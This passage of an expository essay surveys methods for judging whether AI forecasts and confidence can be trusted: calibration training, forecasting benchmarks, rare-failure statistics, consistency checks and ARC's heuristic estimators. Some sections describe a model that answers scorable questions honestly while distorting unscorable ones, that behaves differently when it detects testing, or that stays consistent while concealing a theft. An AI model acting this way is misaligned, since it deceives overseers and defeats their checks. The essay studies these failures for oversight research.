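Damani and colleagues used their reward to train a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

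| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward scored as we would expect if it claimed near-certainty every time. It got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right, and its calibration error was 0.37, which matches the share it got wrong. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before answering lowered the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The new reward halved the error on the other datasets, but it remained large. Damani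 and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that their model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar improvement, from 0.383 to 0.049, with accuracy steady at about 35%. Its analysis suggests that the pretrained model already contained a signal of when it was likely to be wrong, and that training mainly taught the model to express it. If so, a model may contain a good deal of information about how reliable its pattern-based beliefs are, even if it can't give a justification for any of them.

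### Training on real events

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the idea to questions about the news. One question asked whether, before March 2026, the Trump administration would announce an end to or suspension of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. The model saw only articles published by 15 January. Its reward depended only on its final probability and the outcome, not on its written reasoning.

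They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, once with each of five proper scoring rules, and tested each version on 965 others. The table includes three of the rules. The last row shows what a forecaster would have scored by always answering 27%, the frequency of "yes" in the training questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length of response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
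| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Trained with the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Trained with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| Always 27% | 0.204 | 0.015 | none |

The constant answer has the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score, so a developer who looked only at calibration would choose it. All the trained models beat the untrained one. The differences between the rules are less certain, because most of the comparison rests on one training run per rule. The log-trained model forecast about as well as the Brier-trained one while writing less than half as much, and the model that wrote the most was the least accurate of the five trained models. An overseer therefore could not have judged the quality of these forecasts by the length of their arguments.

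### Frontier models' confidence

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

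Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite answering only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the volunteer must have been much better at telling good answers from guesses. But this was only one person, and developers have released stronger models since.

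### Forecasts compared with the best humans

Until recently, expert forecasters were clearly better than AI. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which frontier models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than someone who stated how often such events happen.

The fairest comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which gives the same questions to professional forecasters and to bots, programs that combine language models with news searches. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions and pools their forecasts, then does the same for ten professionals. In the scores below, zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative number means the humans did better.

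| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so these results describe the best systems, not AI forecasters in general.

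ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were exceptionally accurate. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and extrapolated that AI would catch up in about November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026.

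The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the models, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing improving models with a two-year-old human baseline. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, forecasters added that many questions favour whoever has the most data, and that with so many systems entering, one was bound to beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but these criticisms are fair. They apply much less to the Metaculus results, because both teams answered the same questions at the same time.

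The trend has persuaded others. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdrew a year-old judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to humans and AI. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those agents.

A good score can also reflect information that the model merely passed on. Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants may see the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. The benchmark's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the latter is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly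 worse than the price they had seen. None, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Anyone who relies on a model's record therefore needs to know what information the model was given, since it may not have the same information for a new question.

### Questions that never resolve

Turtel and colleagues left out every question without a clear outcome, and their forecasts were for at most 90 days ahead. Many of the beliefs an overseer most wants to check fall outside these limits. No event will ever show whether "qapla" means great success or minor success. The outcome of a forecast for 2050 will come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the model now.

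Outcomes often cannot settle questions about causes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers whether a Democratic election victory would harm the economy. Forecasters can estimate how the economy will do if the Democrats win, and that estimate can be checked if they do. But even a correct forecast would not show what the victory caused, because a bad economy might be why the Democrats won, and nobody can observe how the economy would have done if they had lost.

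Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute hope to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. They can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see its effect. This would let them score a model's causal forecasts against real outcomes. The overseer would still have to judge whether skill at forecasting a game carries over to forecasting an economy. When a question has no outcome, researchers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another.

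### From scored questions to unscored ones

Developers would like to use a model's record on resolved questions as grounds for trusting it on unresolved ones, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. Damani and colleagues found that confidence training carried over only partly to new subjects. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the institute is preparing a new test.

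Even forecasters with excellent records on other topics have predicted AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. This alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is hard to explain as bad luck.

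There is also a reason in principle to doubt the transfer. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for honestly predicting the recorded outcome. Turtel and colleagues used an automated system to decide outcomes from later news articles, so strictly speaking, their model was learning to predict that system's conclusions. For tariffs and elections, those conclusions are nearly always true. For the diamond in the vault, the record might be what the guards believed after watching the camera. A human simulator could then be perfectly calibrated about the guards' beliefs and still fail to report a theft they had missed.

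### Good averages and bad subgroups

A model can have a good overall record and still do badly on one group of cases. Suppose a model reads 10,000 chest scans and states 90% confidence each time. It is right on 92% of the 9,500 scans of adults and 52% of the 500 scans of children. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, even though its answers on the children's scans are barely better than chance.

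Results also vary between groups of questions. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and the wording of books, but slightly underconfident about unknowable facts. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bots lost to the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but beat them on numerical ones, though Metaculus warned that the samples were small.

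The natural remedy is to score each group separately. This works for children's scans, where 500 cases are enough to measure a 90% success rate to within about three points. With 20 cases, the margin grows to 13 points, and an overseer who divides patients by age, sex, hospital and type of scanner will soon have groups that small. The overseer also has to work out which groups to use, which is difficult when nobody knows what features a pattern depends on.

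### Models that recognise a test

A record is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is scoring it. Forecasts of future events have an advantage here over tests on past events, whose outcomes the model may have seen in its training data. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* notes that such leaks remain a concern in interpreting forecasting results.

The wording of a question often shows whether anyone will be able to score the answer. For example, an overseer can check a forecast about what will happen "before March 1, 2026" once that date passes, but "Is this plan safe in the long run?" has no such date. A model that wanted to mislead its overseer could answer every scorable question honestly, earn an excellent record, and distort only its other answers. Forecasting tournaments could not detect this, because they contain only scorable questions.

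*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a related problem in safety testing, in which a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it. Every test result then depends on that strategy. Adding different kinds of test reveals more about the strategy, but all the tests together can't provide more evidence about whether the model is safe than knowing the strategy would. The activation translations discussed earlier suggest that this worry is realistic, since they picked up signs that models suspected a test even when the models had written nothing about it.

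### Failures too rare to show up

A model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested can still fail too rarely for tests to catch the failures. If a model fails on a fraction f of its answers, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all good is (1 − f)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 10,000 answers therefore has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of passing 1,000 checks.

The same formula gives an upper limit on how high the failure rate could plausibly be when checks find no failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing systems trained by reinforcement learning, gives this limit after N clean checks as roughly 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the limit is close to 3/N, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026)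 recounts that medical researchers have recommended such limits for complications that have not yet occurred, because seeing no cases does not mean there is no risk.

| Clean checks | Failure rate they rule out with 95% confidence | Chance that a model failing once in 10,000 answers passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% | 90% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 74% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | 37% |
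| 30,000 | above 0.01% | 5% |

An overseer needs about 3,000 checks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one check finds a failure, the overseer needs about 4,700 checks in total. The checks also have to be a random sample of the cases in which people will use the model, and someone has to be able to recognise a failure. Even with a failure rate of 0.01%, a model that answers a million questions a day produces 100 failures a day.

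The same arithmetic applies to scoring probabilities. Suppose a model claims that its answers are certain to be safe when one in 10,000 is not. The false claim worsens its expected Brier score by only (0.0001)², or one hundred-millionth. The log score would penalize false certainty without limit, but Turtel and colleagues confined all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% to keep training stable. Within that range, the model's forecasts can't distinguish a one-in-1,000 danger from a one-in-a-million danger.

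Some methods estimate the risk of rare failures without first observing them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each of many prompts was to produce a harmful response, even when the probability was tiny. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, which made it possible to extrapolate from a small test to up to a thousand times as many prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods, some of which use a model's internal activity to guide the estimate. Extrapolation is less likely to reveal a failure that depends on one unusual trigger, because similar prompts would give no hint of it. For tests that simply count failures, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that below a certain failure rate, no practical number of failure-free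 trials is informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

Kokotajlo's objection to learning the prior rests on the same arithmetic. Suppose developers train a model on N answers and then use it for 10N more. A model that gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1 in 10N has about a 90% chance of giving none during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano accepted that checking samples ensures only average quality and that failures this rare require other methods.

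Christiano discussed three candidates in 2018. One is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail, so that developers can train the failures away. The search may miss some failures, and adversarial training is especially hard to apply to forecasting, because most questions the second system invents will have no outcome to score. Another is verification, which aims to prove that no input leads to a bad output, but this requires defining "bad" precisely enough for a proof.

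The third is to look inside the model. Christiano reasoned that a model can be competent only at things it has practised, so a skilful and harmful failure would have to use parts of the model that were active during training. Developers could then look for the danger in ordinary cases without triggering the failure. But Christiano warned against repeatedly finding and training away such dangers, because this could leave only the ones that people don't understand.

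## Testing estimates for consistency when no outcome is known

An overseer can't score a forecast for 2050 today, but can ask the model a related question. If the two answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong. This test requires neither the outcome nor the model's reasons, so it works on pattern-based beliefs as well as on derivations.

### Two bets that always win

Suppose a model puts the chance that a new drug will pass its trial at 60%, and the chance that it won't at 50%. Someone who believes those figures should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the drug passes, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bettor could sell that person both tickets for $1.10, pay out $1 whether or not the drug passes, and keep 10 cents.

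Whatever the right probability is, the errors in the two forecasts add up to at least 10 percentage points. Replacing the forecasts with 55% and 45% improves the total Brier score for the two questions from 0.41 to 0.405 if the drug passes, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. But the overseer can't tell which of the original forecasts was further off.

A contradiction can also involve three answers. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the drug passes its trial, a 50% chance that regulators approve it if it passes, and a 50% chance that it both passes and gains approval. Of 100 such drugs, 70 would pass and half of those would gain approval, so the last figure should be 35%. The bettor now makes three trades at the model's prices:

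1. Buy half a ticket on the drug passing, for 35 cents.
2. Buy a ticket on approval if the drug passes, for 50 cents, with a refund if it doesn't pass.
3. Sell a ticket on the drug both passing and gaining approval, for 50 cents.

| What happens | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Total, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and gains approval | +15 | +50 | −50 | +15 |
| Passes but doesn't gain approval | +15 | −50 | +50 | +15 |
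| Doesn't pass | −35 | 0 | +50 | +15 |

The certain profit of 15 cents is the gap between 50% and 35%. Each of the model's figures looks reasonable by itself, but an overseer who knows nothing about the drug can see that they conflict.

### Chess engines that contradict themselves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. It looks for questions whose correct answers must be related in a certain way, even if nobody knows those answers, and checks whether the model's answers are related that way. A single violation proves that the model made an error, although a model that passes every check may still have made some.

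They began with chess because engines already play far better than people. Anyone can see who won a game, but no human can say whether an engine's rating of one position is correct. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Four rules give pairs of positions that should have the same rating, or very nearly the same:

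| Rule | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns changes nothing | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move changes almost nothing | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move changes nothing | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
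| Swapping White's and Black's situations changes nothing | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some are serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made the move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

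Random testing finds such rare failures slowly, so the team also used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters the positions causing the largest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many failures as random search. Unlike adversarial training on forecasts, this kind of search doesn't need known outcomes, so it can score any question it generates.

Looking inside a model can also make the search for inconsistencies more efficient. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact with the highest attention weight flipped half of the model's "no violation" predictions.

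In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. The team then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. Those decisions are inconsistent, even if lawyers disagree about whether the suspects should have got bail.

### Forecasts that don't add up

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They asked each question several times and used the median answer. In a test with reworded questions, they found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong contradictions.

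| Check | Example | GPT-3.5: strong contradictions | GPT-4: strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Will women hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035, or will they not? | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | The same question about banana exports in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | The 100-metre world record can't get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

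GPT-4 improved greatly on the first three checks but little on the last. Fluri and colleagues took this to suggest that complicated checks may stay useful as models improve. They may be right, but the rows are not directly comparable. A gap of just over four percentage points counted as strong for Bayes' rule, because the team took the square root of the discrepancy, while the gap for opposites had to exceed 20 points.

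A fairer comparison between checks needs a common unit. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the bettor's guaranteed profit. They treated a model's probabilities as prices in an automated market whose payments follow the log score. The profit is then the largest improvement in the total log score that someone could be sure of making by replacing the forecasts. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, this comes to

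profit = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, and forecasts of 50% and 51% give about 0.0001, so the measure hardly penalises small random variation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give about 0.057, because a few points make a large difference to the odds near 0% and 100%.

### How well consistency predicts accuracy

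Paleka and colleagues wanted to know whether consistency could be used as a proxy for accuracy when outcomes are years away. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The models being tested could not have seen any of the outcomes in training. The researchers used these questions to build sets of related questions for ten consistency checks. They tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, and asked each question separately so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

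The table gives correlations between how badly forecasters failed a check and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that forecasters who contradicted themselves more also forecast worse.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
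| Opposites add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison, errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check, which the drug forecasts failed, predicted accuracy well on both sets. The check on opposites did not, and on the news questions the forecasters that did worse on it were slightly more accurate. All ten checks together predicted accuracy only a little better than the general knowledge test did, so much of the relationship may reflect that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency a second way, by how far answers stray from what random sampling would produce, the combined correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66.

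These correlations can help rank forecasters, but they don't show which of a model's forecasts to believe, and they come from a small set of forecasters. Even good forecasters failed often. On questions from the forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the strongest reasoning models, failed 58% of the checks that compared its probabilities for an event and its opposite. Failing meant a contradiction at least as bad as giving one 50% and the other 60%. The team has also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether the correlations hold over longer periods.

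### Training against the checks

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program generated a related question, asked the model both, and replaced the original answer with the one the bettor would choose. Repeating this made the model much more consistent on the check used, but didn't reliably improve its results on other checks or its Brier score.

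The drug example suggests why. Changing 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% guarantees a Brier score improvement of only 0.0025 per question, while training on real news events improved the score by about 0.02 in the earlier experiments. Correcting a contradiction adds no information about drugs, and most of a forecaster's error usually comes from not knowing enough.

Instructions to be consistent had similarly narrow effects. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, the rate of strong contradictions between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the rate rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. These increases may be partly noise, since the team used only 104 reworded questions and 51 sets for Bayes' rule, but the results give no sign that improving consistency on one check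 improves it on the others.

A model trained against a fixed set of checks can also pass them without learning anything about the world. Answering 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording but fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. A varied set of checks is therefore harder to cheat. Paleka and colleagues suggested drawing checks at random, or training a second model to invent checks that the first will probably fail. The same danger arises when developers train a model on labels they chose for being consistent with one another.

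### Asking a second model

An overseer can also compare one model's answer with another's. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the conflict may be the only sign of the error when a model is confidently wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a way to make this comparison with little compute. One model answers a question, and a second reads the answer without writing one of its own. The second model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word, and a low average means that it rated the answer unlikely. For example, when a Llama model said that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability.

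They measured how well surprise picks out errors using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they used the first model's own uncertainty while it was writing. The averages cover all the pairs of models they tested on each task.

| Task | First model's uncertainty | Second model's surprise |
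|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 0.595 | 0.727 |
| Recalling trivia without a source text (TriviaQA) | 0.779 | 0.750 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 0.584 | 0.623 |

Surprise helped most with multiple-choice questions, where a second model of the same size from a different family could do as well as a much stronger one. This suggests that the benefit came from different training. When models had to recall facts, the first model's uncertainty was already a good guide. When that task included source texts, surprise worked better if the second model was considerably more accurate than the first, presumably because it needed information the first lacked.

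In arithmetic neither signal was strong, because the error can occur anywhere in a long chain of steps. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing final answers worked far better. Among pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points, this method scored 0.898, against 0.623 for surprise. But one of the checking models solved 90% of the problems correctly, so comparing answers with it was close to using an answer key.

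The method stops working when both models make the same mistakes. When a Qwen model read trivia answers from a Mistral model of almost equal accuracy, the Qwen model's surprise scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The Mistral model's own uncertainty scored 0.847. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, the second model will be right on 90% of the questions the first gets wrong, so disagreement can reveal most of the errors. If half of the first model's errors come from false statements in text that both models learned from, the second will repeat them, and disagreement will miss at least half of the errors.

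Gorbett and Jana used small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and never had a less accurate model check a more accurate one. Overseers of the strongest models will have only less accurate models to check them with. A weaker model's surprise at an answer may then mean only that it can't answer the question correctly itself.

### Consistent and wrong

Estimates can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. A beginner who rates chess positions by counting the pieces will give the same rating after the board is rotated, because the count doesn't change. The chess engine Leela sometimes gives a different rating, yet it would beat the beginner every time. The shifted Welsh dictionary was also consistent, except in the line about sharks eating sharks.

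Fluri and colleagues thought that consistency checks might help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth than when lying. This assumption is plausible for a model that invents each answer separately, but less so for a human simulator, which would work out every answer from one picture of what people believe. If a thief has taken the diamond and faked the camera image, the simulator might give a 99% chance that the diamond is in the vault and a 1% chance that it is gone. Its answers would stay consistent however the overseer worded the question.

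People contradict themselves, so a simulator that copied ordinary raters closely might repeat their contradictions and fail some checks. But training that penalised those failures could lead it to simulate a more careful person, who would be just as wrong about the diamond.

Some predictions also affect their own outcomes. If a model predicts that a plan will fail, the overseer may drop the plan. Then "What will happen?" and "What would happen if we went ahead?" have different right answers, and a check that treats them as one question will report a false contradiction. Fluri and colleagues noted that their method doesn't handle such cases. These cases matter most for the high-stakes decisions people would want a model's advice on.

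### The presumption of independence

Consistency checks can rule out a set of estimates, but they don't provide a way to make good ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has tried to work out what makes an estimate good when there is no proof. It studies mathematical questions, which have definite answers. Mathematicians are often sure of these answers long before anyone can prove them.

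*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a common rule of thumb for estimating the probability that A and B are both true. If we can estimate the probability of each but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply the two estimates, then revise the result if we later notice a connection. The rule gives only a provisional answer because hidden correlations can ruin an estimate, as they did with the 10,000 weak observations.

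The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the chance of both is 1/(ln x)², or about one in 190. Adding up these chances for every x below one million gives an estimate of about 6,200 pairs.

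The two events are related. Any prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, but if x is a prime above 3, x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance. That multiplies the estimate by 1/2 ÷ 2/3, or 0.75. Each larger prime also lowers the estimate, but by a smaller factor.

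| Connections taken into account | Estimated twin pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,200 |
| Division by 2 | 12,500 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 9,400 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,800 |
| Division by every prime | 8,200 |

The actual number is 8,169, so the final estimate is within about 1%. Taking division by 2 into account was valid, but it moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues don't require every good argument to improve an estimate.

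The same reasoning implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, because the chances add up without limit. Nobody had proved this by September 2026, when the OpenAI researcher Weijie Su discussed the problem with 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*. Su had used an internal version of GPT-6 Astra to show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, beating the record of 246 that had stood since 2014. But Su thought a proof for a difference of two was still a long way off.

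An estimate of this kind can be completely wrong. Applied to x and x + 1, the first step again predicts infinitely many pairs of primes. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The method gave its conclusion a probability of 100% because that figure accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

### Estimators and their errors

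Christiano and colleagues wanted a computer program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that could weigh such arguments. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof and outputs "true", "false" or "not proved", whereas a heuristic estimator would take a statement and a set of arguments and always output a best guess. It has to take a set because a new argument can overturn an earlier one.

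They listed six properties that a good estimator should have. It should give the right value for a constant, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. It should accept proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. It should also presume independence until it has a reason not to. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

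An estimator that always takes the midpoint of the range someone has proved can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose A and B are complicated statements about which nobody can prove anything. Either both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is. The estimator gives each of these four possibilities 50%, for a total of 200%. A bettor who sold it a ticket on each for 50 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if its possibility is true, would collect $2 and pay out only $1, whatever the truth. Assuming instead that A and B are independent, and each as likely to be true as false, gives each possibility 25%.

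Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added the principle that an estimator may be wrong but should not be able to predict its own errors. A similar rule applies to forecasters. Suppose someone gives an event a 60% chance and is about to read a report that is equally likely to move them to 80% or to 40%. The average is 60%, so their current forecast is sound. If the report were equally likely to move them to 80% or to 60%, the average would be 70%, and they should raise their forecast to 70% before reading it.

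One of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used tests a simple case of this, namely whether a forecast equals the average of what it would become if a second event did or didn't happen. The principle is harder to state for mathematics, where the answer is fixed and only the available arguments change. The 2024 paper explores several ways to state it precisely.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

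By 2025, the Alignment Research Center had a more concrete goal. Its paper *Competing with sampling* connects this goal with failures too rare to find by testing. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. Random testing would take about 10^18 tries to find one such output. But if someone can establish from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, about three million tries are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which can then be multiplied to get the probability of a catastrophic output.

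ARC conjectures that an estimator with a good explanation of a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling that takes the same amount of computation. Averaging n random outputs gives an expected squared error of

variance of the output / n

so the estimator has to match this error in about the time it takes to run the network n times. The explanation can be about as long as the network itself. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The aim is only to match sampling because some networks may have little structure to exploit, but ARC expects the same estimator to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot.

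The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2^30, or about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find 530 with an even number. Sampling would give an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimator presumes 50% and treats each number as unrelated to the others. It applies the results only to the 1,000 numbers checked, so its estimate for the whole range stays almost exactly at 50%.

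That is much closer to the truth, but only because the numbers do behave much like unrelated coin tosses. This was unproved when ARC wrote, though it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Where such a presumption is false, ARC expects that someone could always give the estimator an argument to correct it, but this is also a conjecture.

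ARC's explanations would be in a formal language and might be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. A program would read them, and people would have to trust the program. Learning the prior, by contrast, needs a text that people can judge. ARC's explanations might also have to be built while the network trains. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If the same is true of a network's weights, studying them after training could be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training adds it, which would supply some of the record that ordinary training doesn't keep.

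### What exists in 2026

ARC has estimators that compete with sampling on a few kinds of problems. One estimates how much of a high-dimensional space lies on the chosen side of many random boundaries, and ARC reported in 2025 that it matched sampling in theory and in practice. The same approach works for some problems about random logical formulas and random matrices.

A more important result is an estimator for simple neural networks with random weights. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and more complicated correlations for each layer from those of the layer before. By 2026, it could estimate such a network's average output more efficiently than sampling. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms.

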